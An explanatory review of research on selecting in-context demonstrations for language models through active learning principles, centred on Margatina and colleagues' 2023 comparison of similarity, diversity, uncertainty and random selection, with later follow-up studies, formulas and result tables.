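# Katerina Margatina on active learning principles for in-context example selection

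## Choosing prompt examples as one round of active learning

A language model can often perform a new task given a few worked examples in its prompt, and its performance depends partly on which examples are used. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) treated choosing these examples as a problem in active learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with selecting data for people to label. They compared four ways of choosing: examples similar to the case at hand, examples to which the model assigns low probability, a varied set, and a random draw. Choosing similar examples worked best overall. Choosing low-probability examples worked poorly, although it is usually a good way to select training data.

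In-context learning is the name for this way of using a model. The examples sit in the prompt, and the model's weights, which training fixed earlier, stay as they are. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The prompt might read:

```
The jokes fall flat and the plot goes nowhere.
negative

I would happily see it again tomorrow.
positive

Two hours I will never get back.
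```

The first two reviews, each with its correct answer, are demonstrations. The third is the test input, and the model continues the text with a label. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call a prompt without demonstrations zero-shot. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the prediction as

ŷ = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

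where C is the set of allowed labels, x is the test input and each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a demonstration. In words, the answer is whichever allowed label the model rates most probable after reading everything else. Here k, the number of demonstrations, is 2. Choosing different demonstrations changes only what stands to the right of the bar, but that can be enough to do harm. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, gave a small Llama model a single demonstration before each of a set of science questions, and some demonstrations pushed its accuracy below the zero-shot level.

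### The usual loop

Demonstrations are labelled data, and active learning is motivated by the time people spend labelling. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which begins with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a small labelled "seed" set. Researchers train a model on the seed set and measure it on a test set. If the score is too low, they use a selection rule, called an acquisition function, to pick a batch from the pool. People label the batch, and the researchers add it to the training set and train again. The loop stops when the model is good enough or the annotation budget, the number of examples that people can afford to label, runs out.

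Random selection is a simpler alternative to the rule because it needs no model to pick the batch. A random batch takes as many labels as a chosen one, so a fair comparison holds the number of labels equal. Margatina and Aletras define the better of two labelled sets, of the same size and from the same corpus, as the one that gives the higher test score when the same model trains on it in the same way. Active learning aims to label a small fraction of the pool and still come close to the score of a model trained on all of it.

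Selection rules fail this test surprisingly often. Margatina and Aletras list several studies in which rules of various kinds did no better than random choice. In one, on answering questions about images, eight methods failed, apparently because they kept picking clusters of outliers. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work in language processing, found that doubt about whether active learning cuts costs is one of three main obstacles to using it, as it was in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier.

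### One selection and no retraining

Margatina and colleagues keep the pool, the labelling step and the random baseline, and they drop the cycle. Their procedure is short:

1. Take a pool of examples.
2. Apply a selection rule once, to pick k of them.
3. Have people label those k.
4. Join the k labelled examples into one text and put a test input at the end.
5. Record the model's answer, do the same for every other test input, and score the answers.

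The aim is to find the k examples that give the highest score on the test set. Margatina and colleagues mention trying every combination as the upper bound on what any rule could achieve, but this is impractical. The smallest training set among the tasks that Min and colleagues used has 250 examples, and there are about 7 × 10²⁴ ways to pick 16 of them, even ignoring their order (which also affects the answer, but which Margatina and colleagues leave aside). A selection rule is therefore a quick guess at a good set. Useful signals that are quick to compute are also hard to find. Osman and colleagues, who still work within the active learning framing, tried statistics of the model's internal activations, and the rank correlation with how much a demonstration helped never exceeded 0.33 in absolute value, where 1 is perfect correlation.

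In ordinary active learning, training on the first batch of labels changes the model. Some cases that were doubtful before are now settled, so the selection rule picks others for the second batch. In-context learning never changes the model's weights, so Margatina and her coauthors choose examples in a single round and argue that a second would make no sense.

That seems a little hasty, because a model with frozen weights still gives different probabilities when its prompt changes, and in-context learning depends on this. One could label four examples, put them in the prompt, find which remaining examples the model is still unsure about, and label four of those. The paper's limitations section suggests several rounds of selection as future work, and warns that doing it efficiently with unlabelled data is "far from trivial".

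Later papers have tried selecting examples in several rounds or stages. *LLMLog* (2025), which extracts templates from computer log messages, spreads a labelling budget over several rounds and then varies the number of demonstrations from message to message instead of fixing k. *ALLabel* (2025) selects examples in three stages for recognising named entities in text. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes a tool called APE that repeatedly looks for ambiguous examples and passes them to a person.

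Selecting examples in a single round with frozen weights requires no model training, which presumably helped the in-context study cover as many models and tasks as it did. By contrast, Margatina and Aletras estimate that a modest experiment with the full loop (five selection rules, ten rounds, five random seeds, five datasets) requires training 1,250 models.

Margatina and colleagues consider both which examples to label when the data are unlabelled and which to show the model when the data already have labels. In the first case labels are scarce, and a budget of 16 means an annotator judges 16 examples. In the second, the limit is room in the prompt. A selection rule can suit one case and be useless in the other. The similarity rule picks a new set of examples for every test input, so it may need the label of almost any example in the pool, which Margatina and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

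The experiments use the same design for both questions. Every example in the pool already has a label, so step 3 is only simulated. The results therefore apply directly to the second question, but they apply to the first only for a rule that could have worked with just k labels in total.

### Models, tasks and settings

Margatina and her coauthors tested 15 publicly available models, ranging from about 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Eight are from the GPT family, from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, up to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. The other seven are from OPT, which Meta released in 2022. These models are now old, and the researchers caution that their findings might not hold for larger or smaller models, or for models with a different architecture.

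The tasks originally come from CrossFit, a benchmark for few-shot learning. Margatina and colleagues took them from Min and colleagues, who had used 26 datasets, and report 15 classification tasks and 9 multiple-choice tasks. In classification, the model picks from a fixed list of labels to judge, for example, the sentiment of a line of verse, whether two medical questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. The multiple-choice tasks include questions about science and everyday cause and effect.

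The paper's appendix lists 14 classification datasets and 9 multiple-choice ones, a total of 23 rather than 24. The missing fifteenth classification dataset is probably one of two others on Min and colleagues' list, one of financial news and one of hateful tweets. The discrepancy should make little difference to the averages.

The number of demonstrations, k, is 16 unless the authors state otherwise, which was also Min and colleagues' default. Min and colleagues found that scores rose little beyond eight randomly drawn demonstrations, so sixteen is unlikely to be too few. All the data and models are English, and the authors accept that this limits how far the findings generalise.

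Some of the evaluation sets are very small. In Min and colleagues' version, the set of tweets about atheism has 52 evaluation examples, so one changed answer moves accuracy by almost two percentage points. Averages over many tasks are therefore more reliable than the result on any single task. Margatina and colleagues give their results as plots, without tables, and they don't describe any significance tests or say how many random draws they used for the random baseline. The order of the rules is clear enough from the text, but the size of the gaps between them mostly isn't.

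### The paper in Margatina's work

Katerina Margatina began the project in 2023 as an intern at FAIR, Meta's AI research group, in London, while she was a doctoral student at the University of Sheffield. Timo Schick and Jane Dwivedi-Yu advised her at FAIR. Margatina (2024) writes in her doctoral thesis, *Exploring Active Learning Algorithms for Data Efficient Language Models*, that she had the idea, built the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Nikolaos Aletras, her supervisor at Sheffield, helped work out the original idea and revise the text. The paper came out in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a major language processing conference.

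It is the third of four publications that make up the thesis. The first is about adapting a pretrained model to a training set that keeps growing from round to round. In the second, Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples*, proposed a selection rule of their own for the ordinary loop. It looks for unlabelled examples that resemble labelled ones and yet get a different prediction. The resemblance comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a candidate x, the method finds the m nearest labelled examples and computes

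s(x) = (1/m) Σ KL( p(y | xᵢ) ‖ p(y | x) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The candidates with the highest scores go to the annotators. Suppose the model gives a labelled neighbour an 80% chance of belonging to the first of two classes. A candidate at 60% then scores about 0.09 against that neighbour, and a candidate at 40% scores about 0.33, so the second is the better pick. Such examples probably lie near the boundary between the classes, where a label has most to teach.

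Margatina and her coauthors started with labels for 1% of the pool and added 2% at a time up to 15%. On seven datasets, their method matched or beat five other rules when the test data came from the same source as the training data. Choosing by uncertainty alone came second. They also reversed the rule on a set of news articles, choosing the examples with the lowest scores. At 15% of the pool, the model was no better than it had been at the start. This work convinced Margatina that a data-efficient model needs hard, uncertain examples, which makes their poor performance in prompts more striking.

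The fourth publication, the position paper with Aletras, matters for how to read the third. Most academic groups can't afford to pay annotators to label data during an experiment, so they simulate the process by hiding the labels in a finished dataset and revealing each one when the rule selects that example. The in-context experiments also treat existing datasets as unlabelled pools.

Margatina and Aletras think simulation can make selection rules look either worse or better than they would in practice. The rules may look worse because curators have often cleaned a published dataset until its examples are much alike, and then a random draw does about as well as a careful one. If the dataset still holds mislabelled or garbled examples, uncertainty rules tend to select them, whereas staff on a real project might throw them away. But the rules may also look better, since published datasets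 often have balanced labels and come from one period, and raw data usually have neither property. Margatina and Aletras lean towards the view that simulation makes the rules look worse, which they present as a hypothesis. They also point out that simulation treats every example as equally quick to label, though examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

In her thesis, Margatina concedes two limits of the in-context paper. Whether the results hold for models outside the range she tried is an open question, and a single round may miss gains that repeated selection would bring. In her concluding chapter, she asks how each round could take account of the examples chosen in the previous one. A more awkward problem she raises is that in many real settings nobody can see the test inputs in advance, so there is no way to make sure the demonstrations resemble them.

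## Choosing examples similar to the test input

The similarity rule fills each prompt with the pool examples that most resemble the test input, so each input gets its own demonstrations. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it under the name KATE in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They had noticed that GPT-3's accuracy on the same sentiment test ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of demonstrations. They then gave the model 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with either the ten nearest training examples or the ten farthest. It answered 46% correctly with the nearest and 31% with the farthest.

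### How the rule works

Margatina and colleagues turn every text in the pool and the test set into an embedding with Sentence-BERT, a network built for comparing sentences. A common measure of how close two embeddings u and v lie is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and less than 0 beyond that. If e(x) is the embedding of test input x, the demonstrations are

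D(x) = the k pool examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the largest cos(e(x), e(xᵢ))

The rule doesn't use the labels yᵢ, so it can choose examples from an unlabelled pool, and only the chosen examples need labels.

In this invented example, embeddings have two dimensions instead of the hundreds that real ones have, the pool holds four film reviews, and k is 2. The first test input, "Two hours I will never get back", has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the second, "I left the cinema smiling", has the embedding (−0.8, 0.6).

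| Pool example | Label | Embedding | Similarity to first input | Similarity to second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jokes fall flat and the plot goes nowhere. | negative | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Long, but worth every minute. | positive | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The worst acting I have seen all year. | negative | (1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| I would happily see it again tomorrow. | positive | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

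The first input gets the review about flat jokes and the one about the long film. The second gets the long-film review again and the one by the person who would go back tomorrow. Together, the two test inputs use three labeled reviews, where a fixed set of demonstrations would have used two. The long-film review is also positive, but it is paired with a negative test input because both are about running time. Embeddings capture what a text is about, and the label doesn't always depend on that.

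### Results across models and tasks

Similarity ranked first in both model families and at every model size. Diversity was usually second, random choice followed, and uncertainty came last. Similarity had a large lead in classification and a smaller one in multiple choice, where the other three rules finished close together. This ranking uses the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. By plain accuracy, diversity ranks above similarity.

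In the most quoted result, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and similar demonstrations, had a higher average classification score than GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters and random demonstrations. Margatina and colleagues conclude that choosing demonstrations well can matter more than model size, at least among the models they tried. However, only the small model had the better prompt, and the comparison covers only classification. In multiple choice, scores rose more clearly with size.

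The advantage over random choice also appears in newer models. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearest-neighbour retrieval with random choice on six datasets, using six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Retrieval scored higher in 35 of the 36 comparisons, but the gaps varied widely. On MNLI, where the model judges how one sentence bears on another, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 66.3% with neighbours and 46.4% with random examples. On multiple-choice science questions, the same model scored 92.9% with neighbours and 92.0% with random examples.

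### Least similar examples and random labels

In one of two checks on their result, Margatina and colleagues reversed the rule and filled the prompt with the pool examples least similar to the test input. Scores dropped at all model sizes, most sharply in classification. They take this as proof that similarity itself is vital, which seems a bit strong. The examples farthest from a test input may also be odd in other ways, such as being fragments or texts of unusual length, and this could explain some of the drop.

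In the other check, they kept the similar examples but replaced the correct labels with random ones. Min and colleagues had done this with randomly drawn demonstrations and found that it did little harm. Yoo and colleagues disputed that finding the same year in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). The dispute matters because, if random labels were good enough for similar examples too, nobody would have to label anything. One could retrieve neighbours from an unlabelled pool and assign their labels at random.

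When the examples had wrong labels, scores fell significantly on almost all the datasets in this check. The exception was RTE, a set of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Margatina and colleagues don't explain why scores held there. Perhaps the models did little better than guessing on RTE with any labels, so wrong labels couldn't lower their scores much.

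Margatina and colleagues agree with Yoo and colleagues that correct labels matter, but Min and colleagues' contrary finding may well be right for the examples they used. A wrong label on a near neighbour of the test input misinforms the model about something very close to the question it has to answer, whereas a randomly drawn example has little to do with that input.

### Why neighbours might help

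Similar examples may help because the model copies their labels. If most of a review's neighbours share its label, a model that repeats their most common label will often be right. Copying would explain why random labels do damage and why the lead is larger in classification, where all examples share one short list of labels. In multiple choice, each question has its own options, so a neighbour's answer is rarely among them. Copying is also a simple strategy, which might explain how GPT-2 did so well.

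Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by taking the neighbours' majority label as the prediction, without GPT-3. On IMDB film reviews, with neighbours from a different review dataset, this was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-3 reached 92.0% with neighbours chosen using the same embeddings. On Natural Questions, repeating the nearest neighbour's answer scored 24.0%, compared with 28.6% for GPT-3 with random demonstrations and 40.0% for GPT-3 with neighbours. Given these gaps, GPT-3 can't have been mostly copying its neighbours' labels or answers.

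However, the result of this test depends heavily on the embedding. With an encoder trained on sentiment, the vote alone reached 92.5% on the film reviews, and GPT-3 with neighbours reached 93.4%. The language model adds little when the embedding already separates the labels. Margatina and colleagues used much smaller models than GPT-3 and do not describe a vote among neighbours. Their appendix plots a "majority vote" baseline without explaining it, but this is probably the score for always giving the most common label. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-2's success came from copying.

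Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that neighbours contain useful detail. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 answered Athens when asked which city Zeus was the patron god of. KATE retrieved a question about the statue of Zeus at Olympia, and with that in the prompt GPT-3 answered Olympia, which the dataset counts as correct. Neighbours can also show what sort of answer a question calls for. When asked "Where did the Dewey decimal system come from?", GPT-3 gave a library as the answer with random demonstrations. It named Melvil Dewey when the retrieved examples included a question about where the formula for the area of a circle came from, with the answer Archimedes.

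There is some evidence that copying can hurt. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the closest, random and most distant examples, using two Llama 2 models that they had adapted to long texts. On two sets of questions about long documents, both models scored lowest with the closest examples, 0.8 to 1.7 points below their scores with random ones. They suggest that the model copies the answer from a very similar example, and that this answer is usually wrong for the new question.

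This evidence is thin because the differences are small, each prompt had only two demonstrations, and the retrieval method matched words instead of comparing embeddings. An and colleagues also didn't check whether the wrong answers were copies. On a third task, summarising meetings, the closest examples did slightly better than random ones. The suggestion is still plausible, since two questions about different documents can be worded almost identically and have unrelated answers.

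Classification has a similar problem, because texts with opposite labels can have very similar embeddings. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited sentences to reverse their sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. The edited sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals. When all 32 demonstrations in a prompt were edited ones, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on unedited sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Qiu and colleagues didn't pick the demonstrations for their similarity to the test input, so the experiment doesn't directly test that selection method, but it does show that examples with similar embeddings aren't always helpful.

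### The labelling cost

The comparison is uneven because the similarity rule needs labels from across the pool, while the other three rules each use one set of k examples for the whole test set. The similarity rule is also the only one of the four that uses the test input to choose examples.

With 1,000 test inputs and k = 16, the similarity rule makes 16,000 picks, which could require as many as 16,000 labels, or the whole pool if it is smaller. In practice, test inputs will share neighbours, so fewer labels will be needed, but Margatina and colleagues don't report how many fewer. Even with the smallest training set, the similarity rule could require labelling all 250 examples, while the other rules require 16 labels.

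This is hard to reconcile with active learning. An annotator with time to label anything near 16,000 neighbours could label the 1,000 test inputs instead, which would make the model's answers unnecessary. The rule's first-place result therefore applies only to datasets that already have labels. Where people still have to do the labelling, diversity might be the better choice because it needs only 16 labels rather than several thousand, even though it scores lower.

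A smaller labelled pool costs less, but choosing similar examples then works less well because the pool is less likely to contain a close match to the test input. Liu and colleagues drew subsets of 1,000 to 70,000 examples from Natural Questions and found that KATE's score rose with the size of the subset, while the score for random choice barely changed.

### Labelling a small set first

Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022) pointed out this hidden cost before the 2023 comparison, in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*. Their method first selects a small set from the unlabelled pool for people to label, before any test input arrives. For each test input, it then retrieves the nearest examples from that set alone. The annotation budget limits how many examples are labelled, and the prompt length limits how many are retrieved. *STAYKATE* (2024) later used a similar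 division for scientific texts, combining fixed demonstrations chosen from a large unlabelled pool with others retrieved for each input from a limited labelled one.

For the first step Su and colleagues designed a method called vote-k. It links every unlabelled example to its 150 nearest neighbours and gives each candidate u the score

score(u) = Σ 10^(−c(v))

The sum runs over the unlabelled examples v that have u among their neighbours, and c(v) is the number of v's neighbours that the method has already chosen. An example with no chosen neighbours adds 1 to the score, an example with one adds 0.1, and an example with two adds 0.01. A candidate therefore scores high when it is a neighbour of many examples that the labelled set doesn't yet cover.

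Vote-k selects the first tenth of its examples this way. The language model then answers the remaining examples in the pool, using the selected ones as demonstrations, and vote-k groups these remaining examples by the model's confidence. It skips the tenth of the groups with the highest confidence and takes the highest-scoring example from each of the others.

With 100 labelled examples, choosing which ones to label with vote-k beat choosing them at random by an average of 5.2 points across ten datasets. With 18, few enough to fit in one prompt without retrieval, the gap was 5.8 points. On six of the ten datasets, 18 examples chosen by vote-k did better than 100 chosen at random.

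Su and colleagues also compared similar and random demonstrations drawn from the same 100 labelled examples, which the 2023 comparison did not do. They used three tasks: HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues), SST-5 (rating sentiment on a five-point scale) and MWoZ (tracking what a customer wants in a conversation).

| How they chose the 100 labels | How they filled the prompt | HellaSwag | SST-5 | MWoZ |
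|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 63.2 | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Random | Similar | 65.2 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Vote-k | Random | 62.5 | 41.6 | 35.6 |
| Vote-k | Similar | 70.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 |

With the same annotation budget, similar demonstrations still outperform random ones, but only by 2 to 4 points when the examples to label are chosen at random. The gain is 8 to 16 points when vote-k chooses them. Vote-k also needs the retrieval step. With random demonstrations, labeling the examples it chose did worse than labeling random examples on two of the three tasks.

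Later papers choose the small set differently. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) selects examples by their estimated influence, also to keep annotation costs down. *VERB-ICL* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks where the answer depends on small parts of a sentence, such as finding names in a text or turning a question into a formal query. It compares texts token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and labels the examples that together best match the tokens of the whole pool. The model then tries to answer each labelled example, using others from the set as demonstrations. When it fails, a second model writes a note on the mistake, and the prompt includes that note whenever it includes the example.

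On six datasets with GPT-4o-mini, this method averaged 46.6 with 16 labels, compared with 38.7 for random labelling. With 64 labels, the averages were 56.0 and 50.7. The choice of examples, without the notes, accounts for more than half of the gain in both cases.

Vote-k did poorly here, with averages of 37.9 and 48.1, both below random labelling. This was partly because its retriever compared whole sentences, while the random baseline used the token-level one. When Bai and colleagues gave vote-k the token-level retriever as well, it averaged 39.8 and 50.6, about a point above random labelling at 16 labels and level with it at 64. Going from 16 random labels to 64 raised the average by 12 points, a larger difference than any of these methods made.

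## Choosing examples the model finds uncertain

The uncertainty rule selects pool examples that the model is uncertain about. If it worked as well for choosing prompt examples as it often does for training classifiers, it would suit a small annotation budget far better than the similarity rule, which can need many more labels.

### Uncertainty in trained classifiers

A trained classifier gives each candidate text a probability for every label. One common measure of its doubt is the entropy of those probabilities:

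H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

A simpler measure, called least confidence, is 1 minus the highest probability the model gives any label. Suppose a classifier gives one film review a 95% chance of being positive and another a 55% chance. Their least-confidence scores are 0.05 and 0.45. Their entropies are 0.29 and 0.99 bits, where the maximum for two labels is 1. The second review is more uncertain by both measures, so it should go to the annotator.

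An idealised case shows how this can save labels. A thousand texts are ordered from most negative to most positive, and the correct label changes at one unknown point. The classifier is least sure about the middle text, and labelling it rules out half of the possible positions. After retraining, the classifier is least sure about the middle of the remaining half, so about ten labels are enough to find the exact point. Ten randomly placed labels would, on average, only narrow it to a stretch of about 170 texts.

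This saving depends on retraining after each label. The ten most uncertain texts, if picked all at once, would be neighbours from the middle of the row, and most of their labels would add very little. So a single round would weaken uncertainty sampling even for a classifier. The 2023 experiments used a single round, whereas uncertainty sampling's good record comes mostly from repeated rounds, which may explain part of the poor result.

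### Perplexity in place of label entropy

Margatina and colleagues used neither entropy nor least confidence. An off-the-shelf language model has no trained classification layer, they reason, so they can't compute a probability for each class. Instead they score each candidate by its perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

Here the text x consists of the tokens w₁ to w_T. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The rule takes the 16 candidates with the highest perplexity.

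Their reason for avoiding entropy isn't convincing. To get an answer to a test input, they already compare the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed labels. They could have done the same for each candidate, without demonstrations, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy. Those probabilities might be unreliable, since a model may favour one label word whatever the input, but they would at least be about the label.

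Perplexity measures something else, as two invented reviews show. The numbers are also invented.

| Review | Perplexity | Chance of positive | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was not what I expected. | 15 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Codswallop, ye gods, from soup to nuts. I loathed it. | 300 | 3% | 0.19 |

The perplexity rule picks the second review, although its label is obvious, while label entropy picks the first. The experiment therefore tests whether texts with surprising wording make good demonstrations, not whether texts whose labels the model is unsure of do. Misspellings, rare names and broken formatting also raise perplexity, and a text full of them may illustrate the task poorly.

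The scoring idea comes from SPELL, a method that Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* for choosing between wordings of a prompt for the same task. They started with a few handwritten prompts and produced many more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into another language and back. Among reasonable prompts, those with lower perplexity tended to work better, though the relationship varied from task to task. Compared with handwritten prompts, the prompts chosen with SPELL raised accuracy by 1.8 points with OPT models and 2.3 with Bloom, another open model family.

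SPELL averages a prompt's perplexity over 1,000 inputs, whereas Margatina and her coauthors scored each candidate by itself. SPELL also looks for the lowest perplexity, but they chose the highest because hard examples are usually the most useful in training. If SPELL's finding carries over from prompt wordings to demonstrations, choosing the highest should do badly.

### Conflicting statements about the results

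In the results section, uncertainty comes last. The paper's list of contributions is more favourable, describing uncertainty as about as good as random choice in the first version, from May 2023, and slightly better than random in the final version. The results section is probably the better guide, because it compares the rules by task type and places uncertainty below random choice in classification. The two were close in multiple choice, which may explain the milder wording in the list of contributions.

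The abstract also changed, having first ended by saying that good selection favours examples with "low uncertainty" that resemble the test input. The final version keeps the point about similarity and says only that uncertainty sampling performs poorly. This is an improvement, because random examples could outperform both the most and the least uncertain ones, so a bad result for the most uncertain examples doesn't show that the least uncertain are good.

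Margatina and colleagues compared the most and least uncertain examples using the GPT models. GPT-2 and its medium and large versions did better with the least uncertain examples. The larger models began to benefit from the most uncertain ones, and GPT-NeoX, the largest, clearly did. The researchers conclude that even larger models will "most likely" do better with uncertain examples, as trained classifiers do.

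This is a lot to conclude from one clear case. GPT-NeoX also comes from a different developer than GPT-2 and was trained on different text, so size may not be the cause. The comparison covers only the GPT family, although the OPT models, which go up to 30 billion parameters, would have been an obvious check. When Margatina and her coauthors grouped models from both families by size, they found the same patterns in the largest models as in the rest. The comparison also leaves out random examples, so GPT-NeoX may do better with the most uncertain examples than with the least uncertain ones but still do worse than with random ones.

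### Uncertainty as changing answers

A different measure of uncertainty has given better results. In *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty for Active In-Context Example Selection*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use language models' tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. They give the model each training example three times, once without a hint, once with the right label as a hint, and once with a wrong label as a hint. With either hint, the prompt presents the label as the truth but also tells the model to think for itself.

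A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so each example gets one of eight three-digit patterns. If the pattern is 111, the model answers correctly even when the hint is wrong. If it is 110, the misleading hint changes the model's answer. Huang and colleagues treat the model as certain about examples with the patterns 000 and 111, and uncertain about the other six. They call the method Unc-TTP.

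They tested it on detecting sarcasm in headlines, detecting humour in short texts, and judging the sentiment of financial sentences. Each prompt had one demonstration per label, so two or three in total. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Repeated sampling means asking the same question three times without hints and choosing examples where the answer changes.

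| Selection rule | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| Similarity | 66.6 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| Perplexity | 67.2 | 77.9 | not tested |
| Repeated sampling | 67.6 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
| Unc-TTP | 70.3 | 81.5 | 85.2 |

Perplexity again did no better than random choice. Unc-TTP beat similarity with all three models, but similarity did worse than random choice with two of them. That isn't very surprising, because two headlines on the same subject can easily differ in whether they are sarcastic. With GPT-3.5, Unc-TTP was only 0.2 points ahead of random choice, and the standard deviations over three runs were 1.5 and 2.3 points.

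Huang and colleagues' way of choosing among the six uncertain patterns may also inflate the method's results. They test examples with each pattern on validation data, a separate set of labelled examples, and keep the best pattern. The best of six may score well partly by luck, and they don't select the random baseline this way. A fairer baseline would draw several random sets and keep the one with the highest validation score. With Llama 2, examples that the model always got wrong led to an average of 69.0, and those it always got right led to 68.1. Both averages are above random choice, so uncertainty can't fully explain the gain.

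The benefit also seems to be specific to the model and to short prompts. Mistral scored 81.5 with examples on which its own answers changed, but 79.3 with examples on which GPT-4's answers changed, barely above its score with randomly chosen examples. With Mistral, Unc-TTP stayed ahead for up to four examples per label, but its advantage shrank on two of the three tasks beyond eight per label. In a task with two labels, eight per label makes 16 demonstrations, the number used in the 2023 experiments.

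Unc-TTP doesn't save any labelling either. Its hints require the correct label for every training example, so people have to label the whole training set before selection begins. Repeated sampling is closer to active learning, because one can see an answer change without knowing which answer is right. Repeated sampling gained 0.4 points over random choice with each of the three models, which is well within the variation between runs.

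All three tasks are somewhat subjective. Huang and colleagues suggest that their method suits such tasks better than tasks that need objective reasoning, which they leave to future work.

### Activation statistics and Meta-Sel

Two papers from 2026 don't measure a language model's uncertainty about the candidates, though they might look like further evidence on it. In the first, an activation study, Osman and colleagues put about 1,000 candidates, one at a time, in front of every test question, which made more than 1.3 million prompts for one set of science questions. For each candidate, they averaged statistics such as the variance of the activations and the largest single value, and compared these averages with the accuracy the candidate produced.

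The correlations noted earlier were weak. On the science questions, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing the candidate with the highest, lowest or median value of a statistic never picked the best one. Osman and colleagues recommend using more reliable scores, such as model uncertainty. They didn't test uncertainty, so their negative result for activations doesn't support using it.

The second paper, *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026), seems to report a large success. It compared ways of choosing five demonstrations for sorting users' requests by intent, with 54 to 150 possible intents. On banking requests, its "uncertainty" baseline averaged 81.6% over five models, compared with 53.6% for random choice. On the other three datasets, it beat random choice by 10 to 21 points.

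However, the appendix describes this baseline as computing "a similarity-weighted label distribution for each candidate" and choosing the candidates with the highest entropy. The entropy is therefore calculated without the language model, from labels and text similarity, which Wang and Jia measure by shared words. They also group the baseline with similarity-based retrieval. The size of the gain also suggests that the rule selects relevant examples. If the 77 banking intents were equally common, five random demonstrations would include the correct intent only about 6% of the time.

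Their own method, Meta-Sel, also selects examples mostly by similarity. It trains a small classifier to predict, from shared words and text length, whether a candidate has the same label as the test input. It averaged 86.3% on the banking requests. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reached 92.3%, compared with 91.9% for ranking by shared words alone.

### Examples that reduce uncertainty about the test input

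Some methods that researchers call uncertainty-based do nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They look for demonstrations that make the model less uncertain about the test input. The candidates themselves needn't be uncertain at all. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, choose the demonstrations c that minimise

H(x | c) = H(x, c) − H(c)

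where x is the test input and H measures how surprising a text is to the model, much as perplexity does. In the earlier example, the test input was "Two hours I will never get back". If the prompt already contains "Long, but worth every minute", a mention of two hours is probably a little less surprising.

Peng and colleagues first retrieve the 30 nearest neighbours of the test input, then score them one by one and, with most models, use the best eight. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this method averaged 77.9% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 76.1% for the nearest neighbours alone. Most of the gain came from distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones and judging whether a passage answers a question. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on each of those two tasks and changed by less than 2 on each of the other five.

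Peng and colleagues think these demonstrations help the model understand the test input. As evidence, they report that scrambling short runs of words in the test inputs lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on one sentiment test from 81.9% to 52.7%. This is weak support, because scrambling can also destroy the information that determines the answer. For instance, it could turn "not good, just long" into "good, not just long".

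The method does seem to work on newer models. In tests by Kweon and colleagues, it beat plain nearest neighbours in all 36 comparisons, by 0.65 to 3.39 points. They also tested a method that minimises uncertainty about the answer instead of the test input, and the two methods' scores never differed by more than 0.6 points.

It is less clear that the reduction in uncertainty is what helps. Kweon and colleagues also tested a method that uses embeddings, without the language model, to pick demonstrations that together cover the words of the test input. It always scored within 0.65 points of Peng and colleagues' method. Perhaps both simply find demonstrations that match the test input better than its nearest neighbours do.

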